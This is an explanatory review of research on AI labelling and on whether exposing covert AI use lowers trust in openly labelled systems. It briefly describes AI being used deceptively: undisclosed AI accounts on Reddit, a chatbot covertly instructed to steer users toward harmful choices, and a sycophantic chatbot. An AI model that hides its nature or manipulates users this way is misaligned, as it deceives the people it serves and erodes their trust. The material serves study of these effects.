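# How revelations of covert AI deployment affect public trust in disclosed AI systems

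## What the question asks and how exposure could change trust

Covert deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) means using AI on people without telling them that it is AI, or without telling them what it is trying to do. Companies, political campaigners and academic researchers have all done it. Journalists, forum moderators or the deployers themselves sometimes expose these cases. Disclosed AI is AI that people are aware of, such as a chatbot they know is a chatbot or an article labeled as written by ChatGPT. The question is whether exposing covert AI lowers people's trust in disclosed AI, whose operators did nothing wrong.

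People who learn that an AI misled them think worse of that AI and of whoever ran it, and in some experiments they also think worse of AI in general. Almost no studies have measured what happens to trust in a particular labelled system that was not involved in the deception. Theory doesn't settle the question, because a scandal about hidden AI could make labels look either worthless or like a mark of honesty, depending largely on who people think chooses to label their AI.

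Much policy now relies on labels. Meta and YouTube, for example, have required creators to label certain AI-made material since 2024 (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026, *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*). If each exposure of hidden AI use also lowers trust in operators who disclosed theirs, honest operators have one more reason not to disclose.

### Hidden identity and hidden aim

A deployer can hide two different things. When identity is hidden, people do not know that an account, author or chat partner is an AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which University of Zurich researchers put undisclosed AI accounts into r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for argument, from November 2024 to March 2025. Astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support with many accounts under one sponsor, is also a case of hidden identity when AI writes the posts.

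In a case of hidden aim, people know they are using an AI but don't know that someone instructed it to steer them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built such a system for an experiment with 488 Americans who asked it for advice. Its instructions were to push each person toward something harmful without admitting to any agenda. For example, the system might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

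The distinction matters because labelling a chatbot as AI addresses concerns about hidden identity but does little about hidden purpose. Someone upset about the Reddit accounts wanted to know that they were AI, and another company's chatbot that introduces itself as AI already meets that demand. Smith and colleagues' participants knew from the start that they were talking to AI, and they were still misled. Because that chatbot was openly labelled, learning afterwards what it was doing gives them a reason to doubt other labelled chatbots.

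Real cases can involve more than either definition covers. On Reddit, users and moderators objected to invented personal identities and demographic profiling as well as to the concealed automation. Any fall in trust after such a case may result as much from the false identities and profiling as from the failure to disclose AI use.

### Whose trust

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in at least four things, and a study of one provides little evidence about the others. The first is the party caught using AI covertly, which in the Reddit case is a research team and its university. The second is the exposed system, made up of the accounts and the language model behind them. The third is other AI that is labelled as AI, such as a bank's customer-service bot. The fourth is human-made content, such as posts by real people in the same forum, whom other users may now suspect of being machines.

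Any change in the last two is spillover, a change in trust in parties or systems that had no part in the exposed deployment. Spillover onto human work can occur without a scandal. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers accuse unlabelled books of being machine-written, and points out that readers can suspect any book whose origin they cannot check. Wariness of unlabelled text could make a person more comfortable with text that states where it came from.

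Many surveys cover AI in general rather than any of these four. A typical item, from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), reads "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" and has seven possible answers. After a scandal, a lower score on that item might mean that people trust labelled assistants less, or that the word "AI" now reminds them of the scandal.

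### How researchers measure it

*Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of trust in AI as people's willingness to accept it, believe its suggestions and decisions, and share tasks with it. This definition includes both attitudes and behavior, and studies differ in which they measure.

Ratings are the easiest measure of trust to collect. Good questionnaires ask about separate components of trust, because people can think an adviser is competent but dishonest. Smith and colleagues asked separately whether AI assistants give competent advice, have their users' interests at heart and are honest about what they are trying to do. They also asked whether people would act on an assistant's advice without double-checking it, which comes closer to the second kind of measure, intended use. The third kind is behaviour. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task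 Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recorded on each of 7,200 trials whether a participant accepted the AI's output or acted without it.

These measures can give different results. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The one-line disclosure did not change questionnaire trust scores or subscription decisions, but readers checked the sources more often. From the questionnaire alone, Prajod would have had to conclude that a short notice does not reduce trust. However, checking a source may be a careful reader's response to new information rather than a sign of distrust.

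The timing of trust measurements also affects what a study can show. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, participants chatted with partners, one of whom was secretly an AI, and rated how much they trusted each one. The researchers revealed the AI afterward in a debrief, then asked participants whether they were surprised and whether knowing would have changed their replies. The trust ratings therefore came from people who did not yet know about the AI. Measuring trust before disclosure is common in research on hidden identity, but it is of little help in understanding the effects of exposure.

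Researchers compare results across different scales by expressing differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, for example, half of the participants saw on-screen warnings that exposed the chatbot's tactics during the chat, and half did not. Agreement that the chatbot had good intentions averaged 3.51 among the warned and 5.02 among the unwarned, a gap of 1.51. Answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.8, and dividing 1.51 by 1.8 gives an effect of 0.84 SD. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.84 SD means that the average warned person trusted the chatbot less than about 80% of the unwarned did; at 0.2 SD, the figure would be 58%. Intention to act on the advice was 0.52 SD lower among the warned, a smaller difference than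 for belief in the chatbot's good intentions.

A fall on any of these measures is not always harmful. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine an insurer that sets premiums using a program that predicts illness. Customers would have good reason to distrust the program even if independent agencies had certified it, because the insurer gains when the program overestimates risk. They add that a person may sensibly trust a system for one task and distrust it for another. If an exposure teaches people to ask whose interests a chatbot serves, some of the trust they lose was unwarranted. The exposure does harm when it leads people to distrust systems that have given them no reason to.

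### What an ideal test would look like

If researchers faced no constraints, they would recruit a few thousand people and tell a randomly chosen half about a real covert deployment, preferably one those people had encountered themselves. The other half would read an equally unpleasant story unrelated to AI, so that a bad mood alone could not explain the result. Everyone would then use a clearly labeled, unrelated AI system from a different operator, and the researchers would record their ratings, their intentions and whether they took the system's advice. Because indignation fades, participants would use the system again three or four weeks later, and the researchers would repeat the measurements.

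Labelling AI lowers trust even without a scandal, an effect known as the label penalty. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect in its title, and *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust by disclosing their AI use. The ideal test therefore also needs some participants to use the same system without its label. It should measure how news of the scandal changes the gap in trust between the labelled and unlabelled versions, which can't be determined from a low score for labelled AI after a scandal.

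It is just as important to include a group that doesn't hear the revelation. Smith and colleagues measured participants' trust in AI assistants in general before they chatted with a manipulative chatbot, and again after telling them all about its hidden aim. Trust dropped, which is evidence about AI as a category. But because every participant had the conversation and heard the revelation, the study can't show how much of the drop came from the revelation and how much from an unpleasant conversation.

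The study closest to the ideal test, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter's *To deceive or not to deceive* (2008), predates today's chatbots. The researchers had 261 people, mostly Berkeley students, play a trust game in a laboratory. One player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. In five of the ten sessions, the supposedly human partner was a computer program that imitated earlier players, and the researchers told the 129 people they had deceived before they went home. A few weeks later, everyone received an invitation to a new study under a different researcher's name.

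Of the people who had learned of the deception, 51% came back, against 58% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deceived women were much less likely to return than other women (43% against 66%), while deceived men were somewhat more likely to return than other men. The deceived participants who returned gave away about as much money as the others and betrayed their partners about as often in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a cooperative partner. More of them made self-contradictory choices between lotteries (14% against 3%), perhaps because they had stopped taking the exercise seriously. Jamison and colleagues interpret these results as qualified support for the rule against deception in experimental economics.

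The experiment actually hid a partner's identity and later revealed it. Participants were divided almost at random, except that the first three sessions had to be honest to give the program something to imitate. Weeks later, they took part in a second study run by an apparently unrelated researcher. The experiment did not include a labelled AI. In the second study, participants were told they were playing with humans, so their behaviour reflects how far they trusted another researcher's word about that. The experiment therefore tested spillover onto human partners, which was slight. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* reports a study with a similar result, although it examined suspicion of deception, which is milder than hearing a confession. Suspicion had no detectable effect on how participants behaved, and the analysis made no effect over 30 times more likely than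 some effect.

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot randomly assign exposure to a scandal. The next best method is to survey the same people before and after one breaks. *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) reports such a study from the last phase of an election campaign. Among supporters of the candidate involved, those who knew most about the scandal lost trust in other politicians. A similar study of an AI scandal would need a survey already under way when the news broke and a question to identify who had heard it.

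### How exposure could act on trust

Exposure could most directly change trust in disclosed systems by leading people to generalise from one AI to all AI. If people think AI systems are much alike, they will treat one system's misconduct as evidence about the rest. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, trace this to a tendency also found in prejudice between human groups, in which people see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. People see algorithms as outsiders too. Their experiments concern errors in government programs, not deception. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, extend the idea to immoral conduct and warn that such generalisation could reduce trust even in responsibly deployed AI. On this account, labelling a system as AI doesn't protect it from distrust, and may do harm by identifying it as part of the suspected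 group.

A second possibility is that an exposure raises people's estimate of how many AI operators deceive the public. Nobody knows the true number, so people guess, and learning that one team ran secret accounts for months gives them reason to think others may still be doing so. They can reach this conclusion without believing that AI systems are alike. The effect should be largest among people who had thought such deception was rare, and very small among those who had assumed every operator did it. Exposing a lone eccentric should also change the estimate less than exposing a large firm that was following its normal practice.

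Exposure could also reduce trust by violating people's expectations. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports experiments in which readers of ordinary messages generally did not suspect AI unless a label mentioned it, although they disliked AI-written messages once they knew. An exposure therefore comes as a surprise, which may do damage of its own. Smith and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When the debrief revealed the chatbot's hidden aim, participants who had chatted without warnings lowered their ratings of its advice more than warned participants did on three of five questions. However, they also started from higher ratings, which left more room for a drop, so the pattern is suggestive at best. If surprise causes the damage, the tenth scandal should reduce trust less than the first. Labelled AI should also lose relatively little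 trust after a hidden-identity case, because it never led anyone to expect a human.

Contrast with covert AI could make people trust labelled AI more, an idea that comes from research on political scandals. In *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, Bless and Schwarz (1991) asked 32 German students to rate the trustworthiness of politicians on a scale from 1 to 11. Half of the students first had to name people involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal somewhat like Watergate. That reminder lowered the rating of politicians in general from 5.0 to 3.4. It raised the average rating of three named politicians who had no part in the affair, from 4.9 to 5.6.

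The proposed explanation is that people include the disgraced politicians when they think of "politicians in general", which lowers their opinion of the group. When people judge a particular uninvolved politician, they instead compare that person with the disgraced ones, and an average politician looks rather good by comparison. The study was small, with eight students in each condition, and the rise for the named politicians fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, a follow-up with 125 students, found the same two effects, though both were weaker when the students also had other politicians in mind.

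If trust in AI works like trust in politicians, the same scandal could lower trust in "AI" in a survey and raise trust in the bank's labelled chatbot. The order of questions matters too. Students who rated the three individuals first, and rated them well after the reminder, then rated politicians in general higher than students who had no reminder did (5.5 against 4.1). A pollster could therefore find that a scandal lowers or raises general trust, depending on which question comes first.

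Generalising and contrast lead to opposite predictions about trust in labelled AI. Which prediction holds depends on whether people see a labelled system as separate from the covert ones or as another of the same kind. Bless and Schwarz wrote that a politician who shares enough with the guilty ones may simply look like another crook. If AI systems seem as uniform as Longoni and colleagues suggest, contrast is less likely for them than for politicians, who have names and faces. A label might set a system apart if people notice that it admits to being AI, but it would link the system to the covert ones if people notice only that it is AI.

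### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on what people believe about labels. Suppose there are 100 operators of AI systems, and people think 20 of them are deceptive. Deceptive operators still label their AI 30% of the time, since they may label it in one place and conceal it in another, or admit to using AI but hide its purpose. Honest operators label theirs 90% of the time, and otherwise forget to or don't know the rules.

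Six of the 20 deceivers and 72 of the 80 honest operators have labelled systems. The chance that a labelled system is deceptive is therefore 6 in 78, or 7.7%. The label is useful because the chance for an operator picked at random was 20%.

Suppose a scandal then leads people to believe that 40 of the 100 operators are deceptive. If their other beliefs stay the same, they will expect 12 deceptive and 54 honest operators to use labels. The chance that a labelled operator is deceptive rises to 12 in 66, or 18.2%, so trust in labelled AI ought to fall.

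But the scandal was about someone who hid the AI, so people may also conclude that deceivers rarely label their systems. If they now think only 5% of deceivers do, then 2 of the 40 deceivers and the same 54 honest operators use labels. The chance that a labelled system belongs to a deceiver drops to 2 in 56, or 3.6%. People then have better reason than before to trust a labelled system, even though they think deception is twice as common.

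| What people believe | Deceptive operators | Deceivers who label | Chance that a labelled system is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 20% | 30% | 7.7% |
| Deception is more common | 40% | 30% | 18.2% |
| Deception is more common, and deceivers rarely label | 40% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Deception is more common, and deceivers usually label | 40% | 80% | 37.2% |

*Invented numbers. Honest operators label 90% of the time in every row.*

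The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In its simplest form, the odds that a labelled system is deceptive equal the odds that any operator is deceptive, multiplied by the ratio of deceivers' labelling rate to honest operators' labelling rate. A scandal can push those two factors in opposite directions. With these numbers, the turning point is a deceiver labelling rate a little above 11%. If people come to think the rate is lower than that, the scandal raises trust in labelled AI, and otherwise it lowers it.

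The last row of the table shows what a hidden-aim scandal might do. In such a scandal, the deceiver labelled the product as AI, or didn't need to because everyone already knew, so people would naturally conclude that deceivers label about as often as anyone else. If deceivers label 80% of the time, the chance of deception reaches 37.2%, and the label has lost nearly all its value as a signal. By this reasoning, exposure of a hidden aim should nearly always leave labelled AI worse off, while exposure of a hidden identity could leave it better or worse off.

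After the hidden-identity scandal, the estimated chance that unlabelled AI is deceptive rises from 64% to 82% if people revise only their estimate of how many deceivers there are, and to 86% if they also decide that deceivers rarely label their AI. In practice, unlabelled material also includes work by people, whom this simple model leaves out and who may come under suspicion too.

The effect depends on the gap between the labelling rates, which can change. In Wu and colleagues' formal model of a content platform, viewers think less of anything with an AI label, and less still of a creator whom the platform catches using AI without disclosing it. Creators weigh the certain loss of approval from labelling against the risk of getting caught, so the rates depend on how good detection is and how large the penalties are. A label can also help someone deceive. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which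 examines how creators credit AI on social media, warns that someone could admit to using AI to remove a small object from an image while concealing that AI had generated all of it, and gain credibility from the partial truth. Where nobody checks labels, people would be right to assume that deceivers often use them.

People don't follow this calculation exactly. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, 240 participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes, but at only about half the rate. If that held for deception too, the 7.7% would rise to around 13% instead of 18.2%. Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When someone finished a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate, their starting guess for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. The experiment asked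 participants to judge a single AI's accuracy from feedback on each trial. Seeing a label as reassuring after a scandal takes a harder inference, because people have to work out which operators would have chosen to use it.

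## How people judge AI that is labelled from the start

The drop in trust caused by an AI label is the baseline for judging how exposing covert AI use affects trust in labelled AI. The drop is just under 0.2 standard deviations in the two news experiments that allow an estimate. Labelling a chatbot that people already know is a chatbot seems to cause no measurable drop.

### News articles

The most reliable estimate comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, an experiment with 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. They belonged to a panel that a polling company recruits at random from postal addresses, so they represent the population better than the online volunteers in most label studies. Everyone read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular state payment to every citizen. Half saw a line at the bottom naming ChatGPT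 as the author.

With the label, confidence in the article's accuracy was 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale. The paper doesn't give this effect in standard deviations, but its margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which makes the effect roughly 0.18 SD. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy did not change detectably.

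The researchers also asked how concerned people were about misinformation in online news generally. Readers of the labelled article were no more concerned than the others. They scored 0.014 points lower, and the margin of error allows for an increase of at most about 0.07. The label made people judge the article more harshly without making them more worried about other online news. But the question did not mention AI, so someone who had become warier of every article by ChatGPT could still have given the same answer.

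Half of the participants first read a short text explaining that generative AI can write like a person and that online news media had started using it. The researchers expected this text to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging.

| | No explanation | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Article without label | 0 (baseline) | −0.05 |
| Article with label | −0.24 | −0.14 |
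| Label penalty | 0.24 | 0.08 |

*Confidence in the article's accuracy, in points on a five-point scale, relative to people who saw neither the label nor the explanation. Calculated from the published estimates.*

The gap narrowed mostly because people rated the labelled article higher. They also rated the unlabelled one slightly lower, but that change could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a neutral introduction made AI seem more normal and the label less shocking. Just over half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If the researchers are right, part of the penalty is a reaction to novelty and should shrink as people get used to AI. But the introduction told people that news organisations use AI, without saying that any had hidden it. News of concealment could easily have a different effect.

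### What earlier experiments found

An earlier American experiment found a penalty of about the same size, but the penalty was to trust in the publisher. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, gave 1,483 people one of three AI-written stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies or the criminal investigation of President Biden's son Hunter. Each story carried the byline of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. A randomly chosen group also saw a label above the story disclosing that the outlet had used AI to produce it. These readers rated the outlet's trustworthiness 5.5 out of 10, against 5.9 from the rest, a difference of about 0.19 SD. They rated the story itself just as accurate and fair as the other readers did.

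More than 80% of the participants, whether or not they had seen a label, wanted news organisations to tell readers about their use of AI. Toff and Simon call this the paradox of AI disclosure, because the outlet lost trust by giving people the disclosure they wanted. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann similarly found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in people and organisations outside journalism.

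Later work found that the label can also make the text itself seem less accurate. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline false, so people didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". They assumed that an AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. The British experiment also found the same drop in perceived accuracy for a full article. Toff and Simon's study had 1,483 readers, so it could have missed a small drop, though probably not one as large as the drop in the British experiment.

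Some experiments find no penalty. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which labels made no significant difference to the accuracy, credibility or sharing of texts. The British researchers suspect that volunteer samples explain some of the disagreement, since volunteers may differ a good deal between studies.

When labels do lower credibility, they often lower it for accurate material. Lin and Zhang found that a label made correct science texts less credible to their 433 readers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people and found that they were more hesitant to believe true claims illustrated with a labelled AI image. A label shows how content was made but not whether it is true, so this caution is only partly healthy.

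In an experiment on AI disclosures in news, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) found that the label made readers consider the source less credible but did not make them feel more manipulated. This may be because readers mostly doubt the machine's competence, whereas the exposure of a covert deployment gives them reason to doubt the motives of the people behind it. The experiment had only 207 participants, so it could have missed a modest increase in feelings of manipulation.

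### Which uses of AI cost trust

How much an AI label reduces trust may depend on what the AI did, which can range from translating a caption to writing a whole article. Trusting News, a nonprofit that trains journalists, and Benjamin Toff ran the largest study of this question in working newsrooms. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added disclosures to real stories. The disclosures usually took a couple of sentences to explain what the AI had done and that a journalist had checked the result, then invited readers to take a survey. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 42% of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said more likely. The other 28% said neither, according to WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI*.

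The survey's respondents were readers of real news outlets, unlike the participants in almost all other label studies. But they cared enough to fill in a survey about AI, and Trusting News thinks many of them felt more strongly about AI than even the average news reader. Some 80% had a degree and 92% were white. The survey also had no comparison group, and it asked people to judge how the label had changed their own trust, which people don't always do well.

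Two accompanying experiments, with 3,995 and 2,008 participants, showed some people a story with an AI disclosure and others the same story without one, which avoided the second problem. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust in the news organisation by a small but statistically significant amount. The drops for AI-written first drafts and summaries could have been due to chance, and disclosing AI translation made almost no difference.

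People give a different order when asked. WVXU reports that they were generally comfortable with AI for background work such as transcription and less comfortable with AI writing stories. The experiments don't establish the reverse order, because a drop that just reaches significance and one that just misses it may be about the same size. But they show little sign that readers penalize AI drafting more than AI transcription.

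Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description and estimates how much each affects people's judgement. Their 683 participants rated news as less trustworthy for every AI task disclosed, though the size of the drop varied between tasks.

Trusting News' result for translation looks like an exception, possibly because many people never saw the label. Some participants in the second experiment could read the disclosure only by moving the pointer over an icon, and in the translation condition 26% of them noticed it. More than 80% noticed labels at the bottom or side of the page. A conjoint experiment lists the disclosure among a handful of features that people are asked to judge, so it's much harder to miss. Everyday reading is probably more like the icon condition. Simon (2026),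 in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 24% of people across nine countries recalled seeing an AI label in the past week.

These studies don't support a dependable ranking of tasks by how much labelling reduces trust. The evidence on wording is a little clearer. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider in which readers found "AI-generated" news less credible than news called "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". That fits Altay and Gilardi's explanation, because "AI-generated" suggests that no person was involved. Creators worry about the same inference. One of those interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* used AI to fit magazine images to a layout but didn't disclose it, fearing that viewers would think the entire post was made by AI and scroll past.

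Studies disagree on whether a longer explanation helps. In the first Trusting News experiment, confidence in the outlet rose as the disclosure added how the newsroom used AI, that a person had reviewed the work, and why the newsroom used AI. Confidence was still highest among people who saw no label or a label saying that nobody had used AI. Prajod found instead that only the detailed disclosure lowered trust scores and subscriptions. The Trusting News result carries more weight because the experiment had nearly 4,000 participants to Prajod's 40, although its stories came from a fictional outlet. Toff and Simon found that listing sources under the story worked better than an explanation of either length and removed most of the label penalty. This may be because readers find sources they can check more reassuring than an account of the process.

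### Which readers mark AI down

When a newsroom discloses its use of AI, trust falls most among readers who trusted the news most to begin with. Toff and Simon found the loss concentrated among people who trusted the news and knew how journalists work, and the later Trusting News experiment found the same. People who distrusted the news rated the outlet poorly with or without a label.

Experience with AI seems to soften the reaction. More than 40% of the newsroom readers who used AI at least weekly said the disclosure made them trust the story more. Mattis and colleagues also found that the penalty varies among readers, particularly with political position and knowledge of how journalists use AI, and sorted participants into five groups with distinct preferences. However, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* that people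 mistrusted news attributed to AI whatever their earlier attitude to the technology. Both findings may be right, since many people use AI every week but don't want it to write their news.

### Chatbots

All this evidence concerns material that readers would otherwise take for human work, but most people who open a chat window today expect a machine. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, which meant treating whatever the user had done as justified. Some participants saw no notice, others saw a banner above the chat identifying the chatbot as AI and not human, and two further groups saw stronger warnings.

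The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on trust, objectivity, quality, feeling understood or willingness to come back. People shown the notice differed from people who weren't by less than 0.08 SD on each measure, and every difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect effects of 0.15 SD, so they would probably have detected a penalty as large as the one for news.

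The most likely explanation is that the banner told people nothing new. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report asking the group without a banner whether they knew they were talking to an AI. But everyone answered a question about objectivity that referred to "the AI chatbot's responses", so by then both groups had the same information. If so, the label penalty comes from finding out that something is AI, and a label has no such effect when that is already obvious.

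A banner adding that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in its moral qualities by 0.18 SD and willingness to return by 0.15 SD. This counts against the rival explanation that eight rounds of agreeable conversation outweigh any banner. People evidently read the banners and responded when the words told them something about the chatbot's behaviour. But no banner measurably changed the effect of the flattery. People who had seen the warnings were about as sure that they had been right in the quarrel as people who hadn't, and no more inclined to make amends.

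Disclosing that a caller is a machine can put people off when they didn't already know it. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when its identity was not disclosed. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence was the same.

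In 2019, people assumed that a fluent voice on the telephone belonged to a person. People also welcome a reason to hang up on an unwanted sales call, so the 80% figure doesn't carry over to an assistant that someone has chosen to open. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, which agrees with the British finding that familiarity shrinks the penalty. Ibrahim and colleagues' result, seven years later, suggests that the penalty may have disappeared where people expect a machine.

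The sales calls also show why anyone would hide an AI. Sales fell by 80% when the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI, so the undisclosed chatbot sold about five times as much. The temptation to conceal is greatest where people still expect a human, which is also where exposure would surprise them most.

### Why a low rating is not spillover

None of these experiments varies whether people have heard about a covert deployment. Random assignment spreads those who have evenly between the labelled and unlabelled versions, so the experiments can measure the label's effect but not how much of the penalty past scandals may have caused. Someone who gives a labelled article a low mark may expect errors, dislike automation, worry about journalists' jobs or remember reading about secret bots, and only the last of these reasons would be spillover.

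Comparing experiments from different years doesn't solve the problem. The penalty Toff and Simon found in 2023 and the British one from 2024 are almost equal in standard deviations, but the first concerns an American outlet and the second a British article, and the labels were different. Both experiments came before the University of Zurich's accounts appeared on Reddit, so that case can't have caused either penalty, though some participants may have known of earlier cases of covert AI use.

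Researchers could test for spillover by making one change to the British design. Half of the participants would read about a newsroom that had hidden its use of AI, instead of the neutral text about AI in newsrooms, and the researchers would see whether the label penalty grew. However, judging by the margins of error in the original, a study of nearly 4,000 people would have a good chance of detecting a change in the penalty only if it were at least about 0.2 points, which is more than the average penalty itself (0.163). Detecting a change half that size would require about 15,000 participants.

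## Being found out compared with owning up

People who hide their use of AI and get caught lose more trust than people who admit it from the start. At least two research teams found this in direct comparisons. The team with the more detailed figures measured an extra loss of about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly twice the penalty for an AI label on news. Both teams measured trust in the person or organisation that had used the AI, so neither result shows how getting caught affects trust in AI that others have labelled.

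### Exposure by a third party

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Participants judged a person or firm that had done a piece of work, such as a professor, a supervisor, an analyst or an investment fund. The researchers compared trust between participants who learned that the person or firm had disclosed using AI and those who did not.

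Disclosing AI use lowered trust in all three examples given by Ober (2025) in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These figures can't be compared with effects in standard deviations, because a percentage fall in a rating depends on where the scale starts.

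Schilke and Reimann also tested ways to reduce the loss of trust. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked the result, did not prevent it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants knew about the AI anyway. That last result seems at odds with the chatbot experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The difference may be that a chatbot notice describes a product, while a professor who admits to grading with AI is describing how they work.

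In one comparison, trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. The article's abstract doesn't give averages for the exposed, self-disclosed and no-mention groups, so it doesn't show how much worse exposure was. Schilke told Ober that exposure by someone else, for example with an AI detector, is the worst outcome for trust. The two researchers conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may still be the better policy.

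They think admitting to AI use lowers trust because it makes a person's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for the setting. People expect writing, grading and design to involve human effort, and someone who admits to using AI seems to have departed from that. In the three of the 13 experiments that tested this explanation, lower perceived legitimacy helped account for the lower trust.

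*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, breaks legitimacy into three parts. In their example, a human resources manager tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The team may think that this isn't how people normally hire (typicality), that she isn't putting in the work (commitment), and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement (authenticity). In a vignette experiment, participants' ratings fitted a chain from doubts about typicality, through doubts about commitment and authenticity, to lower trust. The ratings can't prove that each doubt causes the next, but a replication produced the same pattern.

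Legitimacy explains why people who disclose their use of AI lose trust. It doesn't fully explain why people who are exposed lose more, because the AI may have done exactly the same work in both cases. The obvious difference is that the exposed person kept quiet about it. If people are punishing that silence, an operator that labels its AI has not committed the same offence, although it still has the legitimacy problem.

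### A health agency caught by the press

The most useful numbers come from *The Disclosure Dilemma*, in which Long, Oyewole and colleagues report an experiment they ran with 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Each participant saw four real Instagram posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), covering antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, the posts were made without AI.

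The researchers divided people at random into five groups:

- no mention of AI
- a statement that the CDC had not used AI
- a badge and caption saying that AI had edited the post
- a badge and caption saying that AI had generated the post
- no mention of AI until after the last post, followed by an exposure

Participants read a notice in the survey stating that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI to make posts like the ones they had just seen and had decided not to disclose it. Everyone then rated the agency.

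| What participants learned | Trustworthiness of the CDC | Credibility of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI, or that the CDC had not used it | 5.62 | 6.19 |
| AI use, from a label on every post | 5.61 | 6.01 |
| AI use, from the exposure afterwards | 5.11 | (rated before the exposure) |

*Averages on seven-point scales, calculated from the published estimates. The exposed group's ratings of the posts count towards the 6.19.*

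People rated the CDC 0.50 points less trustworthy when its use of AI was exposed than when it was labelled, a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations (SD = 1.43). The exposed agency still scored more than a point above the middle of the scale, so people on average did not consider it untrustworthy.

Long and colleagues contradict themselves on whether labelling reduces trust in the agency. They list as a finding that disclosure reduces the trustworthiness of the source, but write in their discussion that early disclosure had no effect on the source. The finding comes from averaging two labelled groups with one exposed group, which gives a loss of 0.18 points. When they separate the groups, the loss is 0.01 points for labelling and 0.51 for exposure, so the exposed group accounts for nearly all of the pooled figure.

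The second statement is therefore the better interpretation, at least for trustworthiness, although labelling could still have caused a loss of up to about 0.17 points, given the margin of error. For the CDC's perceived expertise, the researchers report only the pooled loss of 0.19 points, which doesn't show how much of it the labels caused.

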